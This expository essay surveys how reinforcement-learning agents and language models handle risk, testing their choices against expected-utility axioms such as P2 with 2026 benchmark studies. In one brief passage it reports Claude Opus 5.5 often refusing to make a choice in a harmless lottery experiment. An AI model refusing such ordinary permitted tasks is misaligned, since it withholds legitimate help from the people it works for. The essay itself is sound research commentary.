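A learned agent gets its behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules. Its attitude to risk may come from an objective that its designers chose, or it may be a by-product of training for something else. Some objectives produce concave utility and others produce violations of P2, and engineers call both kinds "risk-sensitive". Language models are harder to classify, because most experiments on them measure how cautious they are without showing why.

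### Caution in the training objective

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. Its *return* is the total reward from one attempt at the task. The standard objective is to maximise expected return, which is expected utility with utility linear in return. An agent that meets this objective is neutral about risks to its return, but it may still be cautious about other things. If the designers set the return to the square root of the number of paperclips produced, a perfectly trained agent will choose like the paperclip agent.

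Designers who want caution about the return itself can have the agent maximise the expectation of −e^(−λR), where R is the return and a larger λ means more caution. This *exponential utility* is concave, and the agent satisfies independence because it maximises expected utility. The agent's Arrow–Pratt measure of risk aversion is λ, however much reward it already has. Suppose λ = 1 and the agent can choose a sure return of 4 or equal chances of 3 and 9. It takes the 4, because it values the gamble only as much as a sure return of about 3.69. As independence requires, it still prefers the option with the 4 when each option is mixed with a one-half chance of 100.

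Designers who worry mainly about bad results can have an agent maximise *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average return over a fixed share of the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Suppose an agent maximises the average of its worst half. A sure 4 scores 4. Equal chances of 3 or 9 score only 3, because the 3 fills the worst half, so the agent takes the sure 4. Now suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent gets its chosen option or 100. The safe option still scores 4. The risky option now pays 3 with probability ¼, 9 with probability ¼ and 100 with probability ½, so its worst half averages 6, and the agent prefers it. This reversal violates independence, so no utility function fits both choices.

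The conflict with P2 appears when both options pay the same amount if an event of probability ½ occurs. Otherwise, the safe option pays 4 and the risky option pays 3 or 9 with equal probability.

| Shared payment | Worst half of the safe option | Worst half of the risky option | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | indifferent |
| 4 | 4 | 3.5 | safe |
| 100 | 4 | 6 | risky |

This rule is a case of Buchak's formula with linear utility and a risk function that is 0 up to a probability of ½ and then rises as 2p − 1. Because the function starts flat, the agent ignores improvements to its best cases. It is indifferent between equal chances of 3 or 9 and equal chances of 3 or a million, which violates stochastic dominance. Designers can restore dominance by adding a small multiple of the expected return to the objective, but the agent will still violate P2.

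In a task with several steps, the agent's behaviour also depends on when the training algorithm applies the rule. Suppose a coin toss pays 100 on heads, and on tails the agent chooses between the sure 4 and the gamble on 3 or 9. An algorithm that applies the worst-half rule to whole attempts will teach the agent to gamble after tails, because that plan scores 6 instead of 4. An algorithm that applies the rule separately at each step will teach it to take the 4. These two agents are the resolute and foresighted agents from the debate about money pumps, but here the engineer chooses between them in advance. An observer who saw only the choice after tails would not think the resolute agent was cautious, although its designers trained it to be.

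We can't infer a learned agent's risk attitude from its training objective alone, because the objective predicts the agent's choices only as far as training succeeds. An agent trained to maximise expected return may avoid a good gamble because it rarely saw that gamble pay off. It may also behave differently in situations unlike those it trained on.

### Fine-tuning language models

Most of a language model's training has nothing to do with gambles. Developers first train it to predict text, then to give answers that people rate highly and to solve problems with checkable solutions. Any attitude to risk it acquires is mostly a by-product, but developers can change it with further training on examples, known as *fine-tuning*.

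In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families how likely an event was. In a new conversation, they asked each model to act on the same evidence, with a stated cost for each kind of error. One case involved deciding whether to support a student who might drop out. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who drops out costs 1,000, so offering support minimises expected cost whenever the risk is at least 100/1,100, or about 9.1%. The models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and they changed those probabilities when the question mentioned costs.

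Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on probabilities the models had given earlier, each paired with the action that minimised expected cost. The models became substantially more coherent, even on subjects and wordings left out of the training. But this training also teaches them to be risk-neutral about the stated costs. A model that offered support whenever the risk was at least 5.1% would fail the test, yet it could be maximising expected utility with a utility function on which losing 1,000 is about 18.5 times as bad as losing 100. A risk-weighted agent with linear utility and r(p) = p² would have the same threshold.

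Developers can also train a model to choose among investments with a set degree of caution. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) fine-tuned an open model on a formula that trades an investment's expected return against its standard deviation, with one parameter for risk aversion. They set several target values for that parameter, and the model's choices matched them closely. Their result doesn't show that the caution carries over to other decisions.

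### A sure payment or a coin toss

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, provides the most detailed measurements of language models' caution. In its basic task, a model chooses between a sure payment of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with equal chances of 20 or 0 tokens. The tokens have no use outside the experiment, and the model faces each choice 50 times. Its certainty equivalent is the sure payment at which it is equally likely to choose either option.

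For OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The expected value is 10, but Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as neutral. The sure payments were whole numbers, so a model that gambles against a sure 9 and takes a sure 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5. A risk-neutral model can make these choices if it breaks the tie at 10 in favour of the sure payment. But a slightly risk-averse agent whose utility is the number of tokens to the power of 0.9, and whose certainty equivalent is therefore 9.26, would make the same choices. The pattern was less regular for the smaller models. The certainty equivalent was 10.02 for the "mini" version of GPT-4.1 and 7.06 for the "nano" version of GPT-5.4, but all three sizes of GPT-5.6 were close to neutral.

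GPT-4.1 was clearly cautious, but its certainty equivalent does not show whether the caution came from concave utility or from its attitude to risk. A utility function that raises the number of tokens to the power of 0.714 gives a certainty equivalent of about 7.58, and so does linear utility with the risk function r(p) = p^1.4. Mikaelson and colleagues used only even gambles and acknowledge that they did not separate the value of extra tokens from the attitude to risk, so none of their results can distinguish the two explanations.

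Claude Opus 5's answers varied the most across repeated runs. Its certainty equivalent had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. A larger standard deviation means less stability, as Mikaelson and colleagues assume in the rest of their discussion, although at one point they call Opus 5 the more stable model. Irrelevant details also affected Opus 5 more. Reversing the order of the two options moved its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, and showing all eleven sure payments together instead of one at a time moved it by 1.46. Neither change had any effect on the other three models. An auditor could easily mistake shifts as large as those of Opus 5 for violations of P2.

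*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often models gambled when the gamble had a higher, lower or equal expected value compared with a sure option. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.3, took the better gambles at least 94% of the time and the worse ones at most 10%. When the expected values were equal, most models in the study usually chose the sure option, gambling in only 11% to 38% of trials. They may prefer certainty, or they may be indifferent and just breaking ties. Savage's test with a tiny bonus could show which.

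### When the stakes or the beneficiary change

A model's caution over 20 tokens is a poor predictor of its caution over larger sums. Mikaelson and colleagues offered gambles with expected values from $10 to $10 million, each paying either half or one and a half times its expected value. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the expected value to avoid the risk at $10, and about 15% at $10 million. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

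Mikaelson and colleagues call this inconsistency because behaviour at one scale fails to predict behaviour at another, but it is not inconsistency in Savage's sense. At every scale, square-root utility for the amount won implies a premium of 6.7% of the expected value, and logarithmic utility implies 13.4%, so Opus 5 was a little less cautious than a square-root agent over $10 and a little more cautious than a logarithmic one over $10 million. A single concave function that bends more sharply, relative to the amount at stake, as the amounts grow would fit both results. The function would have to depend on winnings rather than total wealth, because the caution over $10 raises the same difficulty as people's refusals of small bets.

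Some models also chose differently according to who would receive the tokens. The table gives their certainty equivalents for the gamble on 20 or 0:

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
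| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |

The models in the first five rows were at least as cautious when choosing for a human as when choosing for anyone else. This fits the postulates too, because tokens for a user and tokens for the model are different outcomes and may have different utilities. A model may also be guessing what the user would want.

Mikaelson and colleagues next told the models that the tokens would also determine a further outcome: extra computing hardware for an AI, stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour, or money for a human. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards the sure payment. GPT-5.6 did not react at all. It's unclear whether any model believed that the consequences were real, so these results are stronger evidence that the models respond to how the stakes are described than that they respond to the stakes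 themselves.

In more realistic scenarios, models avoided the gamble under every rewording when a low result had a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank. When a low result only meant less revenue or fewer trips, they were often cautious too, but small changes in wording altered their choices. In some cases, most of this instability came from adding an instruction to maximise the quantity in question. A utility function with a sharp drop at the danger point accounts for the steady caution over bridges and banks. The unsteady caution probably comes from models working out the goal afresh each time.

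Mikaelson and colleagues describe Claude Opus 5.5 as extremely risk averse because it refused to choose so often. But refusing is different from taking the sure payment, and it gives little evidence of how the model ranks the two options.

### Models that calculate expected values

Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are steadier and closer to risk-neutral because they calculate expected values and choose the larger one. This calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. In support, they found that the earlier OpenAI models were more risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the sure payments at once, both of which make the calculation easier.

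Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found a similar division among 20 models. They gave each model three pairs of gambles, varying the order of the options, whether the wording described gains or losses, and the kind of explanation they asked for. They gave the same pairs to 360 people in the United States. Among the leading models, those trained to reason at length before answering, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, chose much like an agent that maximises expected payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5 and often changed their choice when the options changed places. Neither group closely resembled the human participants.

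Ge and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing versions of the same open model. Only the versions with extra training in mathematical reasoning chose like expected-payoff maximisers. When the leading models were given a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stated probabilities, they all moved away from maximising expected payoff, and the conversational ones moved much further.

Earlier models had moved in the opposite direction, toward human answers. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put psychologists' questions to models from around the time of GPT-4. On six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Opus gave the usual human answer four times, the smaller Claude 3 Haiku three times and the older Claude 2 once. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made larger models imitate human preferences. Training in mathematics would explain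 why many later models stopped.

A model that always picks the larger expected number of tokens has linear utility in tokens, so it satisfies P2 and passes every consistency test trivially. Passing shows that it can calculate expected values and treats the task as a calculation. This leaves open whether it has any attitude to risk in tasks without stated probabilities.

The St. Petersburg game shows how a model can switch between calculating and giving a familiar answer. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play a version with a first prize of $2 instead of one ducat. Nearly all the models named a modest sum, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on the sampling temperature. When Huang and colleagues limited the game to 20 tosses, which reduces its expected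 value from infinity to $21, 25 or 26 of the 28 models, depending on the temperature, bid the expected value.

These answers violate dominance, a more basic requirement than P2. The unlimited game pays at least as much as the limited one however the coin lands, and sometimes more. At the higher temperature, the median bid for the unlimited game was $10, and all but two models bid the expected value of the limited game. At least eleven models must therefore have bid about twice as much for the limited game as for the unlimited one. No increasing utility function fits this, and neither does risk weighting. The most likely explanation is that the models reproduced a normal human answer to the famous puzzle and calculated an answer to the less familiar one.

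Huang and colleagues also varied the player's wealth between $100 and $10,000. Bernoulli's logarithmic utility implies the bid should rise from about $8 to about $14. Many models changed their bids only slightly or erratically, so it is doubtful that their low bids came from anything like Bernoulli's reasoning.

### What the axiom tests cover

Tak and colleagues tested models separately for completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that generated a chain of reasoning before answering satisfied these axioms more often than models that did not. Prompting or steering models towards an emotion made them somewhat less consistent.

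The test of independence compares a model's choice between two lotteries with its choice after both are mixed with the same third lottery. This structure is right, but the prompt includes an instruction to maximise monetary gain. A model that obeys will calculate expected values and pass, whatever it would have done without the instruction. The sample question is also very easy because one option dominates the other. It pays $30 with probability 67%, while the other pays $20 with the same probability, and both otherwise pay $10. Even an agent with the risk function r(p) = p², or one that maximises the average of its worst half, would answer correctly. Failing such questions is therefore evidence of confusion, and passing them is almost no evidence that a model satisfies P2.

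Without the instruction, reasoning models still tended to maximise expected gains. With reasoning switched on, the small model Qwen3-4B changed from the sure payment to the gamble almost exactly where their expected values crossed. Models that answered without reasoning often gambled at nearly the same rate whether the gamble was better or worse than the sure payment, so they showed no clear attitude to risk.

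Tak and colleagues found a stronger departure from neutrality when the probabilities were unknown. They offered a prize for drawing a red ball, either from an urn with equal numbers of two colours or from an urn with an unstated mix. Most models nearly always chose the known urn. A model could do this and satisfy every postulate, because it might assign red a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Showing a conflict would require offering the same bet on the other colour. A model that again chose the known urn would be treating each colour in the unknown urn as less likely than one half, which is inconsistent because the two probabilities must sum to one.

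Buchanan and Foster tested a different list of conditions on twelve models. Each model chose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, such as a 5% return with a 10% deviation or a 12% return with a 20% deviation, and had to answer with a single letter. The models ranked the investments consistently and turned down dominated ones, but they did worse on two other conditions. Moving an investment within the menu could change how strongly a model favoured it, and so could adding a third investment that was worse than one of the others in every respect.

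Buchanan and Foster call the condition about the third investment *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. It concerns the options on the menu, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence concerns the outcomes inside a lottery, and an agent can satisfy one while violating the other. For example, Buchak's agent makes Allais's choices, but it values each option separately, so adding a bad option to the menu never affects its choice between the rest. These menus also could not have revealed a violation of P2. If returns follow a bell curve, an agent with exponential utility ranks investments by expected return minus a multiple of variance, so choices that trade off the two in this way fit a concave utility function.

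All twelve models were risk averse, which seems to contradict the finding that recent models are risk neutral. The menu listed the expected returns, so the models could have been risk neutral without calculating anything. But they had no room to reason, and the subject was personal investment, where nearly everything written for the public advises people to weigh return against risk. The same model could well be risk neutral about tokens but risk averse about a portfolio.

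### Stable attitudes and prospect theory

A model may have a steady disposition towards caution even if its choices fit no utility function. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) looked for such a disposition in six models and 100 people, using tasks about flying a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. In each task, the participant rated how dangerous the situation was and then chose from actions ranging from cautious to bold. Sun and colleagues measured how boldly each participant acted at a given danger rating.

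Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the exception, as it was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the tasks involving patients and money. Excluding it after seeing the results overstates the agreement. With all six models included, the drone ranking had a correlation of only 0.33 with each of the other two rankings. The measure also depends on how a model uses the danger scale, since a model that gives high ratings to mild dangers will look bold. Still, the study makes it plausible that some models are reliably more cautious than others. The study does not test any axiom, because either a concave utility function or a risk function could make an agent reliably cautious.

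Fitting prospect theory to a model's choices could in principle reveal a violation of independence, because the theory has a parameter for distorted probabilities. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted it to seven models in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*. By their own criteria, the theory described two of the models badly. The estimates for the rest varied widely. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no loss aversion, while losses counted four times as much as gains for GPT-5-Mini.

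Two features of the design limit what these estimates show. Wang and colleagues judged the fit against random choice rather than against a version with undistorted probabilities, so a good fit would not show that the distortion was real. They also forbade GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash to calculate expected values. The estimates for those two models describe their choices under that restriction, and they would probably choose differently without it.

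Role-play also makes a model's risk attitudes harder to measure. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, had GPT-4o and o1-mini answer lottery questions as particular survey respondents in Sydney, Dhaka, Hong Kong and Nanjing. Both models were more cautious than the real respondents, and they were further off in Chinese than in English. These answers show how the models predict people will choose, and a model may also be predicting a person's choice when it answers a lottery question without an assigned role.

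### The missing test of P2

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites a study in which GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on Afriat's index when it allocated budgets, which is more consistent than people usually are. Some utility function over bundles therefore fits its purchases almost perfectly. A risk-weighted agent's purchases would also pass, so the test doesn't show whether the model satisfies P2. A stricter test would check whether one set of probabilities and one utility function for money fit a model's purchases, but Andrews writes that such tests on language models "appear not to exist".

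Andrews proposes using Echenique and Saito's condition both to score models and to train them. The score, E, is the largest number up to 1 at which the purchases fit concave expected utility if we ignore the difference between any two payments when the smaller is at least E times the larger. In the budget-choice example with rain and dry tokens, E is 0.8, because the two purchases no longer conflict once we ignore the difference between 8 tokens and 10. A developer could penalise a model in training whenever it scores below 1. Andrews stresses that a perfect score would guarantee only that some beliefs and some utility function fit the choices, and that those beliefs and that utility function could still be terrible.

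There also seems to be no published test of Allais's choices, or of any pair that differs only in a shared payment, on 2026 models. The three problems Ge and colleagues used do not include such a pair, and Tak and colleagues' test of mixtures includes an instruction to maximise money. Even a clear reversal could be interpreted in more than one way. As Helzner notes, Isaac Levi explained the Allais pattern by supposing that the agent can't fully compare the options, which would violate completeness but not independence.

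A test with a few tokens at stake would probably be uninformative, since many recent models would just calculate the expected values. Large sums are more promising, because GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and both Claude models gave up some expected value when $10 million was at stake. Something other than expected value therefore influences their choices there. This could be concave utility or a special regard for certainty, and varying a payment that both options share would help distinguish the two.
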